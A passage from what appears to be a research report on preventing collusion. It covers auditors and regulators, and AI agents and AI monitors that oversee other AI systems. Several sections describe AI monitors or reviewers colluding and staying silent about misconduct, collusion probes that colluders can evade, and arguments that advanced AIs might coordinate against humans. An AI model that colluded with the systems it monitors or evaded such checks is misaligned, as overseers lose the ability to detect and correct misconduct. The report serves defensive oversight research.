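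These are cases of explicit collusion, so they don't show whether the same models would reach high prices just by reacting to each other. Messages let agents agree on a common price, which seems to be what Keppo and colleagues' five sellers couldn't do. But each agent still has an incentive to undercut that price, and one willing to break its word can disrupt a cartel it helped start.

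## Does randomizing audits stop auditors from colluding with those they audit?

Randomizing can make auditors harder to bribe, but it doesn't stop all collusion. If an auditor's reward for reporting is random and secret, the audited party can't tell how large a bribe to offer, so some bribes fail. In a field experiment in India, a reform that randomly assigned auditors, randomly re-checked their work, and changed their pay cut false reports by about 80 percent. Both approaches give the auditor a reason to be honest, which may not work on an AI monitor that stays silent without a bribe.

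### Three parties and a side deal

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes organizations with three levels, in which a principal hires a supervisor to collect information about an agent's work. For example, a production engineer might inspect a sample of a worker's pieces and report how many are faulty. If the engineer and the worker cannot make side deals, paying the engineer a flat salary is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If they can make side deals, and the principal sees only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's reports may be worthless.

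Side deals in organizations rarely involve cash, because cash leaves evidence. Workers can repay a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining, and defense contractors can hire the officials who once oversaw them. Such favors are easier to exchange in a long relationship, so Tirole suggests making supervisors switch agents fairly often. Outside consultants and anonymous journal reviewers also have less chance to trade favors, since they deal with each client or author only briefly.

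Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, sums up what the principal must do in one condition:

reward for reporting ≥ value of silence to the agent / cost of the side deal.

A cost of 2 means that the agent gives up 2 for every 1 that reaches the supervisor. If silence is worth 10 to the agent, a reward of 5 is enough to get the supervisor to report. To deter collusion, the principal can raise the reward, reduce what silence is worth, or make side deals more costly. Tirole took this cost as given. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) examines colluders who hide private information from one another. They may fail to agree even when a deal would benefit them all, which raises the cost of colluding without any action by the principal.

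### A reward that only the monitor knows

Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, propose creating such a secret on purpose. Suppose an inspector finds evidence against a factory, and hiding it is worth 10 to the factory. If everyone knows that the inspector earns 5 for reporting, a bribe of slightly more than 5 always succeeds and leaves the factory about 5 better off.

Now suppose the regulator draws the reward evenly from 0 to 10 and tells only the inspector. A bribe of b succeeds if the reward is lower than b, which has a probability of b/10. The factory's average gain is therefore

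(b/10) × (10 − b).

A bribe of 3 gains the factory 2.1 on average, and a bribe of 8 gains it 1.6. The best bribe is still 5, but it succeeds only half the time, so it gains 2.5 on average. The regulator has halved the factory's gain from bribery without raising the average reward.

Keeping the reward secret also affects whether the factory breaks the law by polluting. With a known reward of 5, polluting is worthwhile if it saves the factory more than 5, the price of the bribe. With the secret reward, polluting is worthwhile only if it saves more than 7.5.

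A regulator can use the same idea to save money. If a factory would save 6 by polluting, a known reward for inspectors has to be 6 to deter it. A simple secret scheme gives 60 percent of inspectors a reward of 6 and the rest nothing, for an average of 3.6. The cheapest scheme also gives 40 percent nothing, but it spreads the other rewards between 0 and 6 so that no bribe makes polluting profitable, for an average of 2.3.

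In Ortner and Chassang's model, the reward is a wage that the monitor loses if the principal discovers a false report. If the chance of discovery is one in four, a monitor who stays silent loses only a quarter of the wage on average, so each wage must be four times the reward in the example. The principal can't avoid these higher wages by paying a large bonus for every accusation, because monitors would then accuse innocent agents too.

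### When secret rewards fail

The scheme depends on the monitor being unable to prove what its reward is. An unsupported claim does little harm, since a monitor with a low reward would also claim a high one to demand a larger bribe, but proof such as a payslip would be more convincing. The principal must also resist giving every monitor a low reward while agents still fear high ones. Setting the total budget in advance makes this less tempting.

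Randomizing rewards can even help the agent if monitors already have secrets of their own. Suppose inspectors privately differ in how much they dislike lying, and strong dislike is more common than weak. The chance that an inspector would lie for less than x, on top of any lost reward, is (x/10)². A bribe of 7 then persuades 25 percent of inspectors if each is known to have a reward of 2. If half have a reward of 0 and half a reward of 4, the same bribe persuades 49 percent of those with no reward and 9 percent of the others, or 29 percent overall. The factory gains 0.87 on average from this bribe, compared with at most 0.76 from any bribe when the reward is known to be 2.

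The opposite happens if weak dislike is more common. Ortner and Chassang therefore look for signs that a regulator could observe. They prove that some randomness helps if the agent's best bribe under a known wage is at most half of what the agent would lose if prosecuted.

The number of reports doesn't reliably show whether a scheme works, because reports can fall when agents behave better or when more bribes succeed. Comparing report rates among monitors with different rewards is more useful. Suppose most inspectors have a reward of 5 and report 16 percent of factories, while a few have rewards of 2 or 8 and report 10 and 30 percent. The last two rates average 20 percent, which is more than 16, so Ortner and Chassang's proof implies that shifting a few more inspectors from 5 to 2 and 8 would reduce crime.

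Monitors may think random pay is unfair, so a principal might prefer to vary how closely it watches them. In Operation Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. Contractors could then no longer tell whether a normal bribe would work.

An agent might threaten the monitor instead of bribing it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that acting promptly on every report makes threats easier to carry out, because the agent can infer who reported it. To protect the monitor, the principal has to add noise to its response, for instance by sometimes investigating without a report.

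### Secrets on both sides

*Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) describes a scheme that gives both the monitor and the agent a secret, whereas a private reward gives one only to the monitor. In its example, a developer would earn £10 million from a hotel, and an auditor may find evidence that would block it. The regulator could offer the auditor slightly more than £10 million for the evidence, but that is expensive. Instead, it gives the developer and the auditor each a random number between 0 and 1, kept private like a poker hand. If the auditor reveals evidence, the regulator pays £10.1 million to whoever has a number at least twice as large as the other's. Half the time neither does, so the average payout is £5.05 million.

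Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and splitting the hotel's profit equally:

1. A player whose number is almost 1 expects to win the prize about half the time, which is worth nearly £5.05 million. That is more than £5 million, so the player refuses the deal.
2. Everyone can work this out. A player willing to accept the deal must therefore have a lower number, say below 0.99.
3. A player with 0.99 now has the best number among those who might accept. Against them, it again wins half the time, so this player refuses too.
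4. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until nobody accepts.

A mediator could still make the deal work by collecting both numbers and arranging a bribe only when neither player would win the prize. Stapenhurst and Clausen prevent this by replacing the fixed factor of two with a random one that stays hidden until the end, which gives the players a reason to lie to the mediator. The new scheme has the same average cost and, in their model, defeats every form of negotiation.

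The players could also cheat by showing each other their numbers, although the regulator can hand out decoys to make this unconvincing. They could instead agree not to look at their numbers or promise to refuse the prize. The regulator has to prevent both, because the scheme works only on players who know their chances and want to win.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best field evidence. In Gujarat, India, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the readings.

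The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. This slow rotation had not made the audits honest, perhaps because a firm known for leniency also attracts other plants.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
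- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the usual system:

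| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems also reported more violations at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms.

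In response, plants cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated drop in emissions, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1 percent of readings are capped.

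Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only as a package, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of random assignment. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a randomly assigned auditor whose fee is too small still can't afford to take the readings, and an auditor that needs plants to rehire it still gains from being lenient. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, since the pollution reported at plants in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when it began.

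Even the effect of random assignment would have two possible explanations. Random assignment prevented plants from choosing their auditors, which assigning auditors from an alphabetical list would also have done. It may also have kept plants and auditors from making deals before the assignment, and only then would the randomness itself have helped.

The experiment also did not test secret rewards. Auditors knew that 20 percent of readings would be repeated but not which ones, and the plants knew no more than they did, so neither side had a secret to hide from the other. The re-checks made lying riskier for auditors, which raised the price of a bribe but did not make that price hard to guess.

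### Random audits and rotation for AI systems

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* adapts five kinds of human measures to AI: sanctions, rewards for whistleblowers, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. It recommends auditing some AI agents at random as well as those that look suspicious, because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect an audit. An auditor could replay an episode under different conditions, or cut off the agents' messages and see whether they still coordinate. Such tests are much easier with software than with a factory, where an auditor can't rerun past production.

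Human agencies rotate staff so that inspectors don't adopt the outlook of the industry they inspect. Similarly, an operator of AI agents could rotate their partners, their model versions and the AI systems that oversee them. The operator could also retrain the agents on new data or move them to other tasks.

The paper mostly doesn't test these proposals. It reports one simulation of sanctions, in which Chica and colleagues penalized Q-learning agents for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. The paper also cites experiments by Keppo and colleagues as evidence for diversity, but their results for mixed models were weaker than the citation suggests. For random audits and rotation, it offers arguments but no tests. The closest evidence is that collusion among Q-learning agents temporarily broke down when they were given new partners, but a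 supervisor that changes partners has a different task.

The paper also warns that an AI agent's identity is easy to change. A developer could slightly alter a penalized model and release it under a new name with a clean record. That would weaken any scheme that relies on the agent losing future income, including Ortner and Chassang's.

### When the monitor wants no money

AI agents, like foremen and workers, can bribe each other without money. In the earlier example, two AI agents review each other's code, and each repays leniency with leniency. A secret reward for reporting flaws can end this exchange if the reviewers value it. Suppose they face the same payoffs as the two sellers: 10 for mutual leniency, 15 for reporting a flaw and 6 per round once both are strict. The grim-trigger formula implies that reviewers with a discount factor of 0.6 stay lenient for any reward up to 16. If the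 reward is instead 10 or 20 with equal chance, the average is still 15, but a reviewer that draws 20 will report. Reviewers with a discount factor of 0.8 stay lenient for rewards up to 26, so the same lottery would not affect them.

Rotation works better on the patient pair. If an operator separates the reviewers with probability s after each round, future favors from the same partner matter less, and the discount factor δ in the formula becomes δ(1 − s). With δ = 0.8, this new factor falls below the threshold of 5/9 once s exceeds about 31 percent. The calculation assumes that new partners are not lenient with each other from the start. Two copies of one model might be, and rotating among copies would then change nothing.

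Secret rewards have no effect on a monitor that doesn't value them. In *Sweet Lemons*, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) prove that random private payments can prevent collusion completely, at no extra cost on average, but they assume the supervisor cares only about its wage. An AI monitor that shares the monitored system's goals needs no bribe to stay silent, so making bribes harder to negotiate doesn't help.

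Random re-checks can still expose such a monitor, because they compare its reports with the facts and don't depend on its motives. If an operator re-checks a random fifth of all reports, the sample has an 89 percent chance of including at least one of ten false reports. The operator should choose which reports to re-check only after the monitor has submitted them, so that the monitor can't behave well just for the re-check. However, frequent re-checks cost money, and finding a false report does not by itself make the monitor honest. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to change because they wanted to keep their work and later earn more, but the operator of an AI monitor might have to retrain or replace it.

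The re-checker must also be independent. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings were not allowed to audit the same plants, so they had no clients among those plants to protect. If the re-checker is another copy of the AI monitor, it may stay silent for the same reason the monitor did.

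## Can a mixed panel of AI monitors resist collusion?

A mixed panel can resist collusion if its members decide separately whether to report what they see, and if one honest report is enough to start an investigation. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee this. Such models make many of the same mistakes, so a panel can also miss misconduct without colluding. Detectors that look for collusion inside the models mostly pick out agents told to collude, whether or not they did so.

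### Silence without collusion

Suppose the two code reviewers from the earlier example approve code that contains a security flaw. They may be trading leniency, or neither may have noticed the flaw because they learned from similar data and share a blind spot. These cases look the same but need different remedies. A reward for reporting flaws can change what a colluding reviewer does, but it can't help one that doesn't see them. An operator could try to tell the cases apart by giving each reviewer the same code alone, with nothing to gain from leniency. A reviewer that finds the flaw in this test probably noticed it before and didn't report it.

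Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied blind spots by having pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true. If the two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two monitors each miss 20 percent of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, 4 percent of false claims get past both. At a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs from the same model family, 9.8 percent get past both. At 0.26, the figure for pairs from different families, 8.2 percent do. But if the monitor from the other family misses 25 percent, the share that gets past both rises to 9.5 percent, and most of the benefit of mixing families is lost.

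Across 15 open models and five sets of claims, pairs from the same family and pairs from different families shared similar percentages of their misses. Reading each model's verdict off its internal activity gave 9.8 percent for same-family pairs and 8.9 percent for mixed pairs. With another way of reading the verdict, mixed pairs did slightly worse, sharing 8.9 percent of misses compared with 8.4 percent for same-family pairs.

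Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They show both models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, both have certainly made a mistake. If both accept only the false claim, the check finds nothing, so it would miss colluding monitors that gave consistent answers.

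### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks. On another, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent.

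More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 2.2 points more agreement, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in a single model was associated with 5.5 points more. Some overlaps are hard to explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99 percent of cases, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

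Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure:

similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right would agree on about 65 percent of them by chance. If they agree on 80 percent, their similarity is 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

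Models also judge similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One large model from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67 percent of those from a larger, more accurate model by Meta. Judges were generally more lenient toward similar models, even after the researchers took accuracy into account. A judge that has made the same mistake has no reason to object to it, so this leniency need not be a sign of favoritism or collusion, though an observer might take it for either. Kim and colleagues found that similarity also leads judges to overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones.

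AI models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

All these studies used models weaker than the best ones of late 2026. They show that shared mistakes increased with ability among those models, but not whether the trend has continued in stronger ones.

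### Nine judges, two votes

Correlated errors make a panel smaller than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

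All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. In each of three such datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

The usual ways of making the judges differ hardly helped. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Raising the temperature to make the answers more random left the correlation at 0.39, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Noise of this kind therefore seems a poor remedy for blind spots, because the models tend toward the same wrong answer and randomness only spreads their votes around it.

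Some of the overlap may come from the task, since people also disagree about how to read such sentences. But Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same items.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. Together they were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but they did better than any one of them alone. Model family mattered more in this study, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Mixing models also seems to help somewhat in programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron and colleagues found joint failures were less common when models were combined, but that the gain in reliability was less than half of what independence would predict. The paper advises operators to measure the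 correlation between models instead of assuming that models from different companies are independent, and to measure it again whenever a model changes.

A panel's decision rule can matter more than its membership. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best model's 90.5 percent, yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A majority vote discards a right answer that only one model gives. A panel in which any member can call for an investigation would keep that answer, provided that the investigator can work out who was right, but it would also raise more false alarms.

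### The arithmetic of a colluding panel

The same reasoning applies to honesty. Suppose each of ten monitors has only a 20 percent chance of being honest, an honest monitor reports any misconduct, and one report is enough to expose it. If the monitors' dispositions are independent, the chance that all ten collude is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the panel would expose misconduct about 89 percent of the time even though most of its monitors are probably dishonest.

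Now suppose that half the time all ten have one disposition in common, perhaps because they share some part of their training. In that half, they all collude with probability 0.8. The total is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.45.

The chance of a silent panel has quadrupled, although each monitor on its own is exactly as honest as before. The table gives the chance that every monitor colludes for other panel sizes:

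| Monitors | Always independent | Shared disposition 20% of the time | Shared disposition 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 57% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% | 45% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 16% | 40% |

If all the monitors share the same disposition half the time, and each is honest with probability 0.2, going from ten monitors to a hundred lowers the chance that they all stay silent only from 45 to 40 percent. Keeping ten monitors but raising the probability that each is honest to 0.5 lowers it to 25 percent. Past a certain panel size, an operator gains more by making the monitors more honest than by adding monitors.

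These figures also depend on the pattern behind the correlation. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between any two monitors' dispositions, but the same correlation could arise if panels differed by degrees, with members very likely to collude in some panels and less likely in others. One standard model of this kind, the beta-binomial, gives ten monitors with the same average honesty a 54 percent chance of all colluding. Measuring how often pairs of monitors agree is therefore not enough to predict what a whole panel will do.

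If a panel acts only on a majority vote, a shared disposition among its monitors raises the chance of an honest result instead of lowering it. With ten independent monitors, at least six are honest only 0.6 percent of the time. If the monitors share a disposition half the time, the figure rises to about 10 percent, because the whole panel is then sometimes honest together. Both figures are far lower than the chance of having at least one honest monitor, which is 89 percent when the monitors are independent and 55 percent when they share a disposition half the time.

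None of the error studies measured dispositions. Two models that miss the same legal point might still differ in whether they would hide a colleague's misconduct, and two models that make different errors might both hide it.

### AI agents that review each other's work

Language models can start reviewing one another leniently without being told to. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports that Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) observed collusion among agents that review each other's work. The agents discussed the arrangement openly in their shared channel, and a simple program that counted words could identify the colluding groups fairly well.

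Most lax AI reviewing may come from insufficient checking rather than collusion. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models wrote nearly 10,000 reviews of scientific papers, some of which contained planted errors. The models gave higher scores than human reviewers and caught only a small fraction of the 145 planted errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. Changing the stated author hardly affected the scores. The models had no partner to protect, and they could evidently find more errors than they reported but had not checked carefully enough.

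That experiment does not settle whether AI reviewers favor work written by AI. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that in recent audits, AI reviewers inflated the scores of AI-written papers, marked down papers that disclosed risks, and rewarded confident overclaiming. The inflated scores could arise without any loyalty between models, since a reviewer may rate familiar phrasing more highly, as Goel and colleagues' judges did with familiar answers.

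A reviewer built on a different model from the system it checks can catch errors that a reviewer built on the same model misses. But *Beyond fabrication* (2026), summarizing work by Song, says that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. An operator who replaces a strong reviewer with a weaker one from another company may lose more in ability than they gain in independence, as in the example of the monitor that missed 25 percent.

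### Detectors that react to the instruction

An operator could try to catch colluding monitors by using probes. A probe is a small program that tries to recognize a state, such as an intention to deceive, from the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* reported that probes distinguished colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman suspected that the probes were only recognizing the instruction to collude, which every colluder in those tests had received and no honest agent had.

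They built a test to separate the two. Groups of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, discussed a case for four rounds, then voted between the option the evidence supported and a worse one. In some groups, some members received a secret instruction to push the worse option and, usually, a private channel for planning. In others, members received the same instruction plus a note saying they had decided to refuse.

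Mohsin and Rahman measured each detector by the chance that it would give a random colluder a higher score than a random refuser. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The published probe scored 0.46. Their reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88 percent of colluders, but also 85 percent of refusers and 76 percent of agents privately instructed to coordinate honestly. It flagged only 19 percent of agents with no special instruction.

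Training a probe on refusers as well as colluders raised its score to 1.00. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and scored the same replies again, the new probe's score fell to 0.61. In a second task, where the agents reviewed code, it fell to 0.75. Part of this drop may come from showing the probe material unlike anything in its training.

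A decision to collude leaves some trace. In another version of the test, every special agent received the same instruction and could choose whether to obey it. A probe trained on these choices still scored 0.73 in the main test with the instruction removed. But at a threshold that raises a false alarm in 1 percent of honest groups, it caught only 45 percent of attempts, and more training examples did not help.

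The researchers also tested their probes on agents that collude without being told to. They trained a collusive goal directly into some agents, and the probes ranked these well above honest ones (0.93 to 0.995, depending on the probe). On the groups recorded by Shi and colleagues, where collusion had arisen by itself, the probe did no better than guessing (0.50), while the word-counting program scored 0.89.

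Reading what agents write is not a reliable substitute. In 57 percent of the attempts in the main test, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. A program that knew every member's public position in every round caught 5 percent of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. Word counting worked on Shi and colleagues' agents because those agents had no detector to evade.

### Planting a dissenter

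A panel that can't detect collusion could still include a monitor that refuses to collude. Suppose an operator adds one to the ten monitors that share a disposition half the time. The new monitor always reports what it sees but misses 30 percent of flaws. If those misses are unrelated to what the others do, the chance that no monitor reports a flaw falls from 45 percent to 0.45 × 0.3, or about 14 percent.

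A second dissenter lowers the chance of silence from 14 percent to 4 percent if its misses are unrelated to the first one's, but only to 7.5 percent if the correlation is 0.36. If the two are copies that miss exactly the same flaws, the chance stays at 14 percent. Mixing models is thus more useful among dissenters than the small gains in the error studies suggest, provided that the added model is about as capable.

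Some agents dissent without anyone planting them. When Mohsin and Rahman's agents could choose, 560 (about 24 percent) refused to collude and 1,802 joined in, although all were copies of one model. That share is close to the 20 percent in the panel arithmetic, but it does not show how often members of the same group made the same choice. Refusing to collude also falls short of reporting it, and the instructions asked agents who refused for their own honest assessment, not for a report on the others.

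*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes two ways to get agents to report collusion. An operator could add whistleblower agents that are explicitly rewarded for exposing it. The operator could also copy the leniency programs of competition authorities, which spare the first cartel member to confess from penalties. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros this way. The paper recommends less leniency for agents that report later.

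The following numbers show how leniency can turn a small suspicion into a report. Suppose two colluding monitors each gain 10 if both stay silent. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other loses 20. If both report, the first report to arrive earns 5 and the slower monitor loses 20, so each can expect −7.5. A monitor that thinks its partner will report with probability x expects

- 10 − 30x from silence
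- 5 − 12.5x from reporting.

Reporting is better once x exceeds 2/7, or about 29 percent. An operator could create that much suspicion by pairing three monitors in ten with a planted whistleblower, as long as the monitors can't tell which partners are planted. If they can, they will behave well with the whistleblowers and collude with everyone else, much as pricing agents could work around a maverick they recognized. Random assignment helps because it stops monitors from choosing partners they trust.

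### Drexler's case for diversity

The strongest claims for mixed panels concern systems far more capable than people. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could safely get answers from such systems without trusting any one of them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which restates the argument, Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier:

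- There are few participants, and they are similar.
- The scheme works even if some of them refuse to join.
- They can communicate freely.
- They meet repeatedly and see what the others do.
- All of them know all of this.

Designers can arrange the opposite of each condition. They can have several different systems propose answers and others look for faults, so that a single critic can expose a deceptive answer. They can limit which systems communicate and tell each one only what its task requires. They can also use a fixed model that remembers nothing from one question to the next. Tacit collusion in a repeated game depends on the threat of later punishment for defecting. This threat is removed for a model without memory, because it can't punish past defections and has no future payoff to protect.

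Drexler argues that developers would want most of these features anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers. He has stressed that the argument does not depend on limiting the systems' intelligence. It does assume that designers control what the systems know and whom they can reach, that collusion fails unless every system joins, and that people can recognize a true objection when one critic raises it.

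### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks such arrangements would fail against systems much smarter than their designers. If 20 such systems would all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, he argues, it is rash to assume they won't find a way to cooperate. Even without exchanging messages, each could model how the others are likely to reason and cooperate if it expects enough of them to do the same. People could not take part in this cooperation because they cannot predict the systems well enough.

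The leniency example shows how this could work. Suppose a monitor thinks its partner is as likely to report as not. By the formulas above, it expects −5 from silence and −1.25 from reporting, so it should report. Now suppose there is some chance that the partner reasons in exactly the same way and will make the same choice. If so, each gets 10 if they stay silent and −7.5 if they report. When that chance is above about 18 percent, silence has the higher expected payoff.

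This calculation requires a disputed theory of rational choice. A monitor that treats its partner's decision as fixed would ignore the mirroring and report, since its own choice cannot cause the partner to do anything. Under logical decision theories, an agent should instead choose as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* presents an argument that advanced systems will reason alike because good reasoners converge, while poor ones make different mistakes. It treats this argument as plausible but unnecessary, arguing that more ordinary motives would be enough for an alliance.

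More capable models share more mistakes, which weakly supports the idea of convergence. But models that choose the same wrong answer on a test may still be unable to predict whether another model will betray them. Mohsin and Rahman's agents were copies of one model, yet a quarter of them refused a scheme that the others joined.

Yudkowsky also expects advanced systems to be able to read one another's code, and so to agree on shared goals that give each as much as it could have won by fighting. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) doubts that it would work quite like this, because a system's goals may not be clear from its code, and the others may not be sure that the code it shows them is the code it runs.

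Yudkowsky accepts that two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but doubts that today's training methods could produce such systems. His reply also assumes that the systems have goals beyond their assigned task, and that each knows enough about its situation to see what it could gain by cooperating. Drexler's design tries to prevent the systems from having either those goals or that knowledge.

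Part of the dispute is about what would settle it. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him. When a critic objected that copies of a model might cooperate, Drexler agreed and said designers should treat copies as a single source. Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could do enough to protect people from stronger ones built soon afterwards.

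Experiments on present models cannot show what far more capable ones would do. The error studies also have not tested Drexler's design, because the models in them differed mainly in who made them. Kohli's nine judges all had the same task, information and prompt. Critics with different tasks and information might share fewer errors. They would need to, because critics that all find a deceptive answer convincing will let it through even if none of them is colluding.

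## What do noise and mavericks cost?

Most of the cost of a planted seller comes out of the other sellers' profits, whether or not they were colluding. A little noise causes a small loss, but doubling the noise roughly quadruples the loss. A panel of monitors either flags many innocent cases or loses accuracy. Random checks find fewer problems than well-targeted ones until colluders learn what the operator targets.

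### A planted seller

Garra's random entrant lowered the average price of two colluding language-model sellers from 1.73 to about 1.33. The demand formula of the standard simulated market shows who paid for this. The customers' benefit, meaning what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, is

100 × μ × ln(1 + the sum of e^((a − p)/μ) over all products).

At the experiment's average prices, this gives the following amounts per round:

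| | Two colluding sellers | With the planted seller |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each original seller | 31.2 | 12.4 |
| Profit of the planted seller | none | 10.0 |
| Customers' benefit | 48.2 | 91.6 |

Customers gain about 43, partly from lower prices and partly from having a third product to choose from. The extra product would have been worth 20 to them if the planted seller had entered at a price of 1.47 before the others reacted, but only 6 if it had entered after they cut their prices.

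Profits and customers' benefit together rise by about 16 per round. The planted seller makes a profit of 10 per round before fixed costs such as rent and staff. If those costs are below 10, the seller can cover them itself. If they are between 10 and 16, a regulator has to subsidize the seller, though the market as a whole still gains. If they are above 16, the seller costs more than it adds.

Honest sellers also lose profit. The agents that Garra gave the undercutting prompt were not colluding, yet the entrant cut their profits from about 19 each to 11. A regulator that planted a seller in a market without collusion would cut the existing sellers' profits by about two fifths.

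Prices below the competitive level could also drive sellers out. With the entrant present, each original seller would earn 13.9 at the new competitive price of 1.39. A seller with fixed costs of 13 could therefore survive ordinary competition but not a price of 1.33. If it closed, the remaining seller's best price against the entrant would be 1.47, and the customers' benefit would drop from 91.6 to 71.5. That is still well above the 48.2 they had under collusion, but the market would depend on the planted seller for one of its two products.

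Lower profits may also discourage investment. If a seller improved its product so that every customer valued it 1 cent more, and all prices stayed the same, the seller would earn an extra 0.71 per round at the colluding prices, 0.47 at the competitive price for two sellers, and 0.31 with the entrant. Garra's experiment kept quality fixed, so it can't show whether sellers would invest less.

A more aggressive planted seller protects customers better but earns less. If it charged 1.10 and the others stayed at 1.33, customers would gain another 14 and its profit would fall to 5.4. Garra's hidden penalty raised the customers' benefit to about 68 without a new seller. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty took only 4.7 percent of the profits of agents with the profit prompt. But a regulator has to know the competitive price to calculate such a penalty.

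### Noise in prices and data

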